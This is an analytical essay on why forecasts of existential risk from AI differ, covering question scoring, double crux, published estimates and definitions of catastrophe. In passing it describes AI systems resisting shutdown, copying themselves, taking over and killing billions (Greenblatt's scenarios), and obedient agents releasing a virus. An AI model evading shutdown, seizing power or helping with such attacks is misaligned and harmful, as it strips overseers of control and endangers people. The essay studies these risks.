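Six questions scored zero for the median person in both camps, including questions on popular topics such as US growth, testing, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Many participants thought 4% growth would be unremarkable or have no clear bearing on the risk. Another of the six asked for four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems developing sub-goals, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any aim. Both camps cared about that tendency, but one concerned participant said examples would be easy to produce. A question can therefore score zero because its wording sets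 the wrong threshold, even if the topic matters.

The scores also don't show whether people would raise or lower their estimates. Whether the world economy would grow very fast by 2070 was the most informative question for the concerned group, but six of its members thought such growth would mean less risk and five thought it would mean more. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

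The scores also don't measure cause and effect. Someone who expects more risk if the government regulates AI may still think that regulation helps, but that governments would act only after something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have taken into account everything that a "yes" would tell them about the world.

Another question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. By their own forecasts, the answer would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The concerned group's median estimate would be 20% after a "yes" and 23.75% after a "no", and the sceptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

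But these were ten-minute guesses about how the participants would react to something they thought unlikely, and people may react quite differently if it happens. Both of the institute's measures depend on such guesses.

Because each camp had only 11 people, most of the ranking is also uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues tested it by repeatedly drawing random groups of 11 from the same participants, with some people appearing more than once. The questions about fast growth and alignment researchers' views stayed near the top for the concerned group. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, and the order of the lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

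The median score for each person's own best question is higher, at 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. The two examples of single forecasters were built to match these figures. Both medians are probably too high, because each person's best score is the largest of up to 37, and picking the largest tends to select hasty or mistaken answers.

### Interviewing experts for better questions

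The participants may have missed better questions. In a separate study, McCaslin and colleagues looked for such questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters.

Each interview took about an hour. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named an event that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and that would greatly raise their estimate. They gave a new estimate assuming the event had happened, then repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram showing how much each event changes the probability of the final outcome. A $1,000 prize for the most valuable questions encouraged people to think hard about what would change their minds.

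The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would affect their views. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions, chosen by a filtering process, with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. The questions from the interviews for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Those for 2050 to 2070 were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

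A question about AI causing large-scale deaths and the world responding ineffectively scored highest, at 6.34% of an oracle's score. The best question for 2030 scored 3.55%. It was about whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best popular question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

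Eight raters are very few for comparisons like these, especially since one rater can shift a mean score a lot. If one person scored a question at 40% and the other seven scored it at 1.5%, the average would be about 6.3%. The popular questions are also an easy standard to beat, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected these for how informative they are about extinction. The study supports the idea that deliberately looking for informative questions helps, but the factor of nine could easily be very different with other raters. The study also doesn't separate the benefit of the interviews from that of the filtering.

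The interviews did draw attention to neglected subjects. About 20% of the questions they produced were about harm done by AI, compared with 7% of a larger set of questions from the websites, and 20% were about alignment, compared with 12%. A larger share of the website questions were about how fast AI would advance.

As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harm the most informative, and experts were more interested in alignment. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but the same institute ran both with similar kinds of participants.

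### Why one near-term question rarely settles a large disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because if they had one they would already disagree less. There can be exceptions. Their report includes an imaginary pair, who put the risk at 1% and 40%, for whom a question about explosive economic growth by 2030 would remove nearly all the disagreement. But the two must put the chance of such growth at 1% and 44% while agreeing almost completely about what it would mean for the risk. Their whole argument would then be about the economy over the next few years, which is much easier to investigate than the fate of humanity by 2100.

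The real camps' initial risk estimates differed by a factor of 250. If they agreed on the risk after a "yes" and that a "no" would make it negligible, their probabilities of a "yes" would also have to differ by a factor of 250 to explain the whole gap, such as 50% and 0.2%. Among the questions for 2030, the largest difference between the camps' median probabilities was a factor of 45, on whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size. Even after a "yes" to that question, their median estimates of existential catastrophe would be 37% and 0.32%, still more than a hundred times apart. Most of the disagreement is about the consequences of events by 2030, or about what happens later.

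A low estimate also limits how likely a person can think a large increase is. To be consistent, a sceptic's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer to any question. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to an answer that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%.

A question that closes in 2030 also covers only the first seven of the 77 years between the project and 2100, and the sceptics expected most of the important changes to come much later than the concerned group did. The two groups may picture different events for the same question. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned person might imagine one holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that technically counts. They would then seem to disagree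 about how to interpret the evidence, even if they would react identically to the same event.

### Why the scores don't add up

Twenty questions that each remove 5% of a disagreement would not necessarily remove all of it, because the questions may overlap. In the adversarial collaboration, the question about evaluators finding dangerous abilities appeared twice with slightly different wording, once for a ten-minute forecast and once for an hour-long one. The concerned group's median scores were 1.74% and 1.35%, which add up to 3.09%, but anyone who learned the answer to one version would learn almost nothing more from the other.

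Most pairs of questions overlap less than that, but the answers to many pairs still share a cause, as correlated premises do. If AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, it is also more likely that AI will write and release better AI without permission, so learning the answer to one question leaves less to learn from the other.

Adding scores can also give too low a total. Suppose a bet pays out if two fair coins land the same way up. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of winning at 50%, so each coin scores zero, but seeing both settles the bet. Some questions about AI may work like this. News of a very capable system might be good or bad depending on whether researchers have solved alignment, and learning only one of the two might barely change someone's estimate.

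To learn how far the camps would converge if they knew all the answers in 2030, researchers have to ask about several answers together. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't do this, so their results don't show how far the camps would converge. McCaslin and colleagues did so on a small scale. They asked their superforecasters how likely particular combinations of answers to four questions were, and what the risk of extinction would be after each combination. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations, but ten have 1,024, far more than anyone could forecast carefully.

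## Finding the source of a disagreement through conversation and text

Forecasters can only score questions that someone has thought to ask. Two people who disagree can also look for the right question themselves by working out which underlying belief divides them. One method is double crux, developed by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops.

### Looking for a shared crux

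Suppose one person believes a claim, A, and another thinks it is false. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about, where the believer would give up A if they learned that B is false, and the doubter would accept A if they learned that B is true. In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

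Finding B is progress even if nobody yet knows whether B is true, because the two people now agree on what the answer would mean. In *Double Crux*, a version written for the organisation's handbook, Sabien defines success as both people accepting the same if-then statements.

In terms of probability, a double crux is perfect when two people agree on what the risk would be if B were true and what it would be if B were false. Their estimates then differ only because they have different credences in B.

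Two hypothetical people, Nora and Sam, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 30% and 2%. They should first check that they mean the same thing by "existential catastrophe", because vague words can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent of the CIA, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

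Nora and Sam then separately write down what would change their estimates, so that neither anchors on the other's answer. Nora writes that she would drop to 1% if people could still shut down the first AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. Sam writes that he would go up to 35% if they couldn't. When they compare notes, each accepts the other's figure. B is therefore the claim that people will be unable to shut those systems down. Nora gives it 85% and Sam gives it 3%, which produces their estimates of 30% and 2%.

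Next they imagine that B has been settled and check whether their views would change. Sam might notice he would still feel fairly safe if B were true, because he doubts such systems would want to do harm. Then B is not his crux, and they have to keep looking. If their views would change, they repeat the process on B, since nobody can observe it today. They might arrive at the question of whether models get better at evading shutdown gradually or in sudden jumps, which evaluators could test.

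### Cruxes, supporting reasons and shares of the gap

Most reasons people give in an argument are not cruxes. A supporting reason makes a belief more likely, but the person would keep the belief without it. Sabien warns that someone who is trying to win may bury their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the opponent wastes time on the others. People also do this innocently. According to an Effective Altruism Forum entry created by Pablo, critics often raise an objection that isn't their "true rejection", so they would still reject the view even if the objection were fully answered.

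A claim can also be a crux for only one of the two people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, Yael's estimate would have been 11 points higher if evaluators found dangerous AI abilities than if they didn't, while Blake's would have been nearly the same either way.

A premise can account for a large share of the gap without being a double crux. Alignment difficulty accounts for the largest share of the gap between Carlsmith and Garfinkel, at 39%, but settling it would bring them to agreement only if the premise turned out to be false. Both would then put the risk by this route at zero. If they learned that it was true, Carlsmith's estimate would be 12.8% and Garfinkel's 2.7%, still nearly a factor of five apart.

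Whether a premise is a crux also depends on the belief in dispute. Accepting Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty would cut Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 1.9%. That would change Carlsmith's mind about whether the risk is above 3%, but not about whether it is above 1%.

### When there is no crux to find

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ, partly because a belief can rest on many weak considerations. For example, someone who starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 on catastrophe and then finds eight independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, ends at 1 to 4, or 20%. Refuting any one piece would lower the estimate only to 11%, so none of the eight is a crux, although together they raised it from 0.1% to 20%.

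When no single consideration would change someone's mind, CFAR advises them to say so and carry on, for example if they have eight "co-cruxes" of which any five would be enough. *A taxonomy of cruxes* uses the term "conjunctive crux" for several considerations that would change someone's mind only in combination. The term is useful, but two people who disagree still have several things to investigate instead of the one they hoped for.

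Lewis adds that cruxes can be asymmetric. Nora's estimate might depend on how hard alignment is, and Sam's on whether anything could physically kill everyone. People can also agree on the direction of a consideration but disagree about its strength, which leaves them no yes-or-no claim to settle. For example, Nora and Sam might both accept that small AI disasters would make governments more careful, but one might think this halves the risk and the other that it barely matters.

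Lewis approves of arguing collaboratively but thinks double crux adds nothing for people who already do so. Sabien acknowledges that the technique has not yet been formally studied, and CFAR describes the search for cruxes as the weakest part of its teaching. A reader of the handbook also objected that participants examine each other's beliefs when they should be looking things up. The reader compared one such discussion to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly, without opening a book on surgery.

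The hardest differences to find may be ones that neither person would think to state. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, johnswentworth (2024) calls such a difference a "delta". Two people's models of the world could differ in only one number, which is 5 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the two people could still disagree about many things. In AI risk, the number might be how far success on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. A disagreement about this number, like one about takeoff speed, could look like several separate disagreements.

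A delta is also easy to get wrong, because one side usually proposes it. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* thought the post had traced much of a long-running disagreement to one difference in worldview, but still asked someone from Christiano's side whether the description was accurate.

### Two people who changed their numbers

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published a step-by-step estimate of the probability of AI doom and revised it several times. He used the "Doom Train", a list of eleven claims by the podcast host Liron Shapira. Each claim is a reason not to expect doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", and so a "stop" where someone might get off the train. Robins assigned probabilities to the stops to get a first estimate, then lowered it for three reasons from outside the list. Past predictions of doom had failed (a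 factor of 0.75), superforecasters thought the risk was low (0.2), and AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed (0.6).

| Robins's estimate | From the stops | Adjustment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, first version | 30.6% | × 0.09 | 2.76% |
| Before the debate | 37.5% | × 0.09 | 3.38% |
| After the debate | 37.5% | × 0.224 | about 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.2% | 60% weight on superforecasters | 17.42% |

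The first change came when an Anthropic paper about misaligned behaviour in AI agents persuaded Robins to lower his estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. The second change came in a debate between Robins and Shapira, which Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. They spent about ten minutes on whether intelligence leads to moral goodness, to which Robins gave a 30% chance and Shapira 2%. Robins said he could perhaps be argued down to 15% or 20%, but wanted to hear from a supporter of the idea first.

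That argument did not affect the final 8%, which came entirely from weakening the three outside adjustments to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. On a log scale, 76% of the rise came from trusting superforecasters less. Shapira had pointed out that one well-regarded forecasting group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%, and that some of the very low forecasts might predate ChatGPT.

Robins called the adjustments Bayes factors but multiplied his probability by them, when a Bayes factor should multiply the odds. Applying the same numbers to the odds would have given a probability of about 5% before the debate and 12% after it.

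By August 2026 Robins's estimate had doubled again. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) was surer than before that AGI would arrive by 2040 and more doubtful that intelligence brings goodness. He was also more hopeful that people would stop a misaligned AI in time, because recent incidents had drawn attention without being catastrophic. Under his original adjustments, these changes would have raised his estimate only from 3.38% to 3.8%.

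Nearly all of the increase came from the adjustments. Robins dropped two of them and replaced the third with a weighted average of the superforecasters' median of 0.88% (for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050), weighted at 60%, and his own 42.2%, weighted at 40%. He admits that the weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have made the adjustment logarithmically. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%, so the choice of average affects the estimate far more than a year of AI news did.

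In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview published by Shapira, the economist Noah Smith gave a different reason for changing his estimate. He had previously put the risk of civilisational collapse from AI at perhaps 1%, and now put the risk of extinction or collapse at about 10%. His view of superintelligence had hardly changed, and he still thought it very unlikely to kill everyone. But he had started to consider a route to catastrophe he had neglected, in which a person tells obedient AI agents to design and release a deadly virus.

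Smith was not entirely consistent about how his estimate had changed. When asked what he would have said a year earlier, he first answered about 10%, then explained that this would have been his answer if he had known what AI agents would be like. He also said that he had questioned AI models about the risk and "badgered" them up from 1.5% to 10%, so their agreement is weak support for his figure.

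### Comparing arguments from podcast interviews

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the arguments of people who may never have spoken to each other, using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models labelled each premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

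On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as conflicting, meaning one person couldn't hold both conclusions. They then looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers settled their other differences.

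| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. If disagreements fell on premises at random, the two columns would match. Instead, forecasts cause more than twice as many root disagreements as expected from how many forecasts there are, and facts cause only half as many as expected. This fits the adversarial collaboration, in which the two camps mostly disagreed about what would happen.

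Speakers often use facts that nobody would contest, such as Roman Yampolskiy's premise that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. Such premises raise the factual baseline without adding disputes, which makes the shortage of factual disputes less striking.

The 7,526 pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so they are far from independent. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, which put the excess between 6.4 and 16.9 percentage points for causal claims and between 11.1 and 19.0 for forecasts. They did not resample speakers, some of whom contributed several conclusions, so these ranges are probably too narrow.

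More importantly, the percentages count every disagreement equally, however much it affects the risk estimates. Two guests could have three root disagreements, one of which accounts for nearly all the difference between their estimates. The 40.1% for causal claims is therefore not a share of the gap in the sense used for Carlsmith and his reviewers.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the published comparisons is between Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of extinction risk are near opposite ends of the range. The models found seven clashes between their arguments, three of them roots:

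- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, so that people could recover from failures (a causal claim)
- whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance (a fact)

The other four disagreements follow from the first root disagreement. For example, LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safer by refining them over decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men's disagreement isn't about values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable.

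The comparison makes a long argument much easier to follow, but its details are debatable. In both the second and third roots, a claim of LeCun's conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance. Settling whether people could recover from a serious failure might resolve both, which would make them one root. The third is also labelled as a fact, although it is about whether a past pattern will continue.

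Even their conclusions conflict less directly than they seem to. LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence forever. Someone could accept that there is no permanent guarantee and still think the risk is manageable, as people do with aircraft. LeCun and Yampolskiy do disagree about the risk, but their conclusions don't quite show where.

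People checked only part of the process. Two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the AI-written summaries, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the first round, in November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. In June 2026 they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. The checks didn't test whether the models correctly judged which premises clashed, what type each clash was or which clashes were roots, and the main results depend on those judgements.

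The models also had to supply premises that speakers never stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection rest on at least one such premise, and 42.5% of the value judgements were supplied this way. Koçak and colleagues argue that including these premises keeps the method from overlooking conflicts over values. But the models add whatever would make the argument coherent, which may not be what the speaker believes. They could easily attribute the same reasonable-sounding premise to two guests with different values.

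The interviews come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests and steered them towards science and technology. Another programme might bring out more arguments about fairness or who should control AI. The method can pick up such disputes. On AI companions, values and definitions were points of disagreement more often than expected from the premises, although there were too few conclusions for the difference to be statistically significant.

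### When people divide the problem differently

Comparing premises works best if people break the problem up in the same way, and often they don't. Robins merged two of Shapira's stops because they seemed to cover the same question, and split another into three. He counted "alignment by default" as a reason AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe, while Shapira would have put it under whether alignment is a solvable problem. If each had given a number for the solvable-problem stop, the numbers would have referred to different things.

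Shapira doesn't claim that the probabilities for the stops can simply be multiplied, and has suggested that an AI doing the job properly might use 11,000 stops. A year later, in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Shapira (2026) defended three claims instead: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did. Carlsmith's chain covers only misaligned AI, so it doesn't include the third claim.

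Carlsmith's six premises don't cover Smith's virus scenario either, because the AI in it does what it is told. If Smith had assigned probabilities to those premises before and after changing his mind, the figures might have been almost identical, even though his overall estimate rose tenfold.

The podcast data show the same mismatch on a larger scale. One of the pessimists' main arguments was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans (14 chains of reasoning). Someone could accept this and also accept one of the optimists' main arguments, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term (10 chains). Koçak and colleagues matched the two sides' arguments to shared questions by hand, relying on their own understanding of the debate.

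A shared list can make people seem to agree when they don't. Before their debate, Robins's estimate based on the eleven stops was 37.5% and Shapira's overall estimate was about 50%, so their views seemed close. But Robins's overall estimate was 3.38%. On a log scale, the stops explained only about a tenth of the gap between the two overall estimates. The rest came from three adjustments Robins made for factors outside the stops.

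People still need a shared list to have matching numbers to compare. But they can write out their own steps before they see anyone else's, and then ask whether they believe the resulting total. Each can also imagine adopting all of the other person's figures and ask whether they would then accept that person's overall estimate. If Robins had done this with Shapira's figures for the stops, he would still have multiplied the result by 0.09.

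## Different definitions of catastrophe and different time horizons

Even two people who agree on every step can give different totals, because "the risk from AI" can mean several things. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2070, a 20% chance that it takes over if it arrives, and a 20% chance that a takeover leads to human extinction. That person could truthfully report any of these figures:

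- 20%, for a takeover if advanced AI arrives by 2070
- 12%, for AI arriving by 2070 and taking over (60% × 20%)
- 2.4%, for AI arriving by 2070, taking over and causing extinction (12% × 20%)

Two people with identical beliefs would seem to disagree by a factor of more than eight if one reported the first figure and the other reported the last. On a log scale, 24% of this apparent gap comes from assuming that AI arrives, and 76% comes from counting only extinction.

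### Definitions in use

Published estimates differ in the same ways.

| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Assumes AI arrives? | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 2070 | No | 5.1% |
| Future Fund, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI | None | Yes | 15% |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | No | 5% (median) |
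| Forecasting Research Institute's project, 2023 | Extinction, or at least a million years with a population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year | Extinct or collapsed by 2100 | No | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptics) |

The Future Fund's estimate is nearly three times Carlsmith's, but the fund assumes that AI arrives. Making the same assumption raises Carlsmith's estimate to 7.9%, which closes 40% of the gap on a log scale. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the fund's estimate includes catastrophes after 2070 and Carlsmith's does not.

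The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected to this in a comment on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. He estimated that the institute's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover.

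Greenblatt expects that, by default, the economy will grow enormously after a takeover and whoever is in power will keep some humans around. In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources. The population never falls below a million and world output keeps rising, so the institute's question would resolve as "no catastrophe". In another scenario, AI systems gain legal rights and gradually earn most of the world's wealth without killing anyone. Greenblatt counts this as an existential catastrophe too, but accepts that people might disagree about how bad it is.

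Josh Rosenberg replied that the team had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes permanent dystopia and the loss of humanity's long-term potential. They struggled to find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether either had happened, and their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

Very broad definitions have the opposite problem. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that asking whether the future will fall short of its maximum potential tends to produce especially high estimates, because people are unlikely to arrange things perfectly. Someone could give a high estimate without expecting anything most people would call a disaster.

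Estimates depend on the choice of outcome even when one person makes them all. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses historical comparisons to set rough starting probabilities for what superhuman AI might do. Its estimate of the expected degree of AI control over the world is far higher than its estimate of the chance of extinction, with existential risk in between.

### Mass death and extinction

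Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much their definition mattered by also asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe.

Dividing the existential medians by these new ones gives about 63% for the concerned group and 12% for the sceptics. These are rough estimates of the probability each group would give that a disaster of that size also ends in extinction or permanent collapse. By these estimates, about a third of the log gap between the groups comes from disagreement about what happens after most people have died. The estimates are rough because they combine medians and because some existential catastrophes might unfold too slowly to kill 60% of humanity in five years.

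People also have to decide what counts as caused by AI. One sceptic put the probability of mass death at 1.5%, partly because the question included any disaster that would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. The sceptic expected AI to become so widespread that almost any such disaster, apart from an asteroid strike, would probably involve it.

The same issue came up in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some panellists thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own. Two people could therefore expect the same pandemic but disagree about whether to include it in their estimate.

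People can also change their estimates because they reconsider what the definition of catastrophe covers, not only because they change their minds about how dangerous AI is. One concerned participant in the 2023 project cut their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't immediately die out. One sceptic raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after realising that a collapse before 2100 could count even if extinction came later. The sceptic then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that the economic threshold implied the death of at least 85% of the population.

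Some differences in definition matter little in practice. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that, on typical worldviews, people should probably act much the same whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely. In the example at the start of this section, that change would raise the chance of extinction from 1.2% to 10.8%, while the chance of takeover would stay at 12%.

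### Forecasts for the next thousand years

The two camps in the 2023 project look much closer when the question covers more outcomes and a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and very low well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
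|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the published totals of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. By comparison, the concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The new question both broadened the outcome and extended the deadline, and the broader outcome accounts for about three-quarters of the narrowing between the camps, measured on a log scale. With the deadline still at 2100, adding the other bad outcomes cuts the ratio between the camps from 167 to 4.6. Extending the deadline to 3023 then cuts it to 1.3. The narrowing therefore doesn't show that the camps disagree mainly about when disaster will come. The survey didn't ask about extinction alone over a thousand years,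 so we can't tell how far a longer deadline by itself would have narrowed the gap on extinction.

The groups also had different bad outcomes in mind. The next table adds up their medians for related questions about the period before 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, from misuse, AI's own intent or accident | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
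| Very low well-being, without either of the above | 3% | 6.5% |

Most of the sceptics' total comes from futures in which people survive but are miserable, which the sceptics thought were more likely than the concerned group did. The survey defined very low well-being as a score below 4 out of 10 in the median country, where the score for 2020 to 2022 was 5.7. This category included misery that people deliberately cause with AI, for example through a global surveillance state. Two people might both report a 30% risk but want to fund different work, because one wants to prevent extinction and the other wants to prevent such a state.

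The total also depends on how one calculates it. The sceptics' four medians in the first table add up to about 110%, because each median can be a different person's estimate. Adding their medians for the three periods gives 39.6% instead of 30%, almost the same as the concerned group's 39%.

The survey is good evidence that these sceptics were not confident AI would turn out well in the long run. But the groups were small, and most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, so the survey is weak evidence about the size of the long-run risk.

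### Converting between time horizons

To compare a forecast for the next decade with one for 2100, people sometimes assume that the risk in each decade is constant. If r is the chance of catastrophe in each decade, provided it hasn't already happened, the chance over n decades is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% per decade, the chance of one between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 is 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 would give 74%, which is too high because it counts the risk of catastrophe even after one has happened.

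A constant rate is a poor assumption for AI, though it may be reasonable for asteroid strikes. The risk may be small until AI becomes capable enough to take over, high for some years after that, and then low again if people learn to control it. Surviving the dangerous years would also be evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. Everyone in the next table gives 10% for the next decade.

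| Belief about the risk | Chance by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|
| All the danger falls in the next decade | 10% |
| Equal chances of 20% every decade and no risk at all | 40% |
| 10% every decade | 54% |
| 10% in the next decade, then 30% in each later one | 91% |

A ten-year forecast therefore sets a minimum for the same person's forecast for 2100, but doesn't show how much higher it should be.

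A constant rate fits the LEAP forecasts badly. The panel's experts gave these median chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If each date means the end of that year, the medians for rapid progress imply a risk of roughly 2% per decade until 2050 and 1% per decade afterwards. For slow progress, the risk is about 0.2% per decade until 2030, 0.5% per decade from 2030 to 2050, and 0.2% per decade afterwards. Extending the pre-2030 rate to 2100 would give a risk of 15% for rapid progress, which is too high, and 1.3% for slow progress, which is too low.

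The deadline also affects how much difference fast progress seems to make. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but the medians for 2030 differ by a factor of 12.5.

Estimates that assume AI arrives and set no deadline for the catastrophe need a different conversion. Someone who accepts the Future Fund's 15% and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070 should put the chance of a catastrophe from AGI built by then at 9% (15% of 60%), if the risk doesn't depend on the arrival date. The chance of a catastrophe *by* 2070 is lower, because AGI built in 2069 might not cause one until years later. To estimate it, they would also have to forecast the delay between AGI's arrival and the catastrophe.

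Some estimates can be compared without converting them to the same outcome and deadline. Evan Hubinger estimated that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, while the sceptics gave 7.6% for any of the bad outcomes before 2100. The sceptics' question covered more outcomes and a much longer period, so if they agreed with Hubinger, their figure should be higher than his. Hubinger gave his estimate three years later, and the sceptics may have changed their minds since, but differences in outcome and deadline can't explain this gap.

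### How the form of a question changes the answer

The format of a question can also change people's estimates for the same event. In a public survey connected to the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they were asked for a percentage.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about why respondents gave different estimates in percentages than in odds. One thought people associate percentages with events such as elections, whose chances usually lie between 5% and 95%, and odds with rare events such as winning the lottery. Another suspected that the examples of very unlikely events shown to respondents had lowered their answers, and proposed testing this by swapping the examples between the two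 formats.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the public effect would be a factor of 1,000. Testing the effect on experts would provide much better evidence than reasoning from their expertise.

AI researchers' estimates also depend on how questions are worded. AI Impacts, the group behind Grace and colleagues' survey, says in its *FAQ* that it asks similar questions in several ways because earlier answers depended on the framing. In its 2022 survey, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, but 10% when the question specified that the cause was people failing to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people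 answered the two questions, and many respondents give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion could have doubled the median. EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* reports means ranging from 9% to 19.4% across similar questions in AI Impacts' surveys.

Asking for the probability of each step instead of one overall probability can have a larger effect. One sceptic in the 2023 project also answered a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises. The final probability from that series was about a hundredth of the sceptic's direct estimate, although the sceptic thought both were meant to describe the same outcome.

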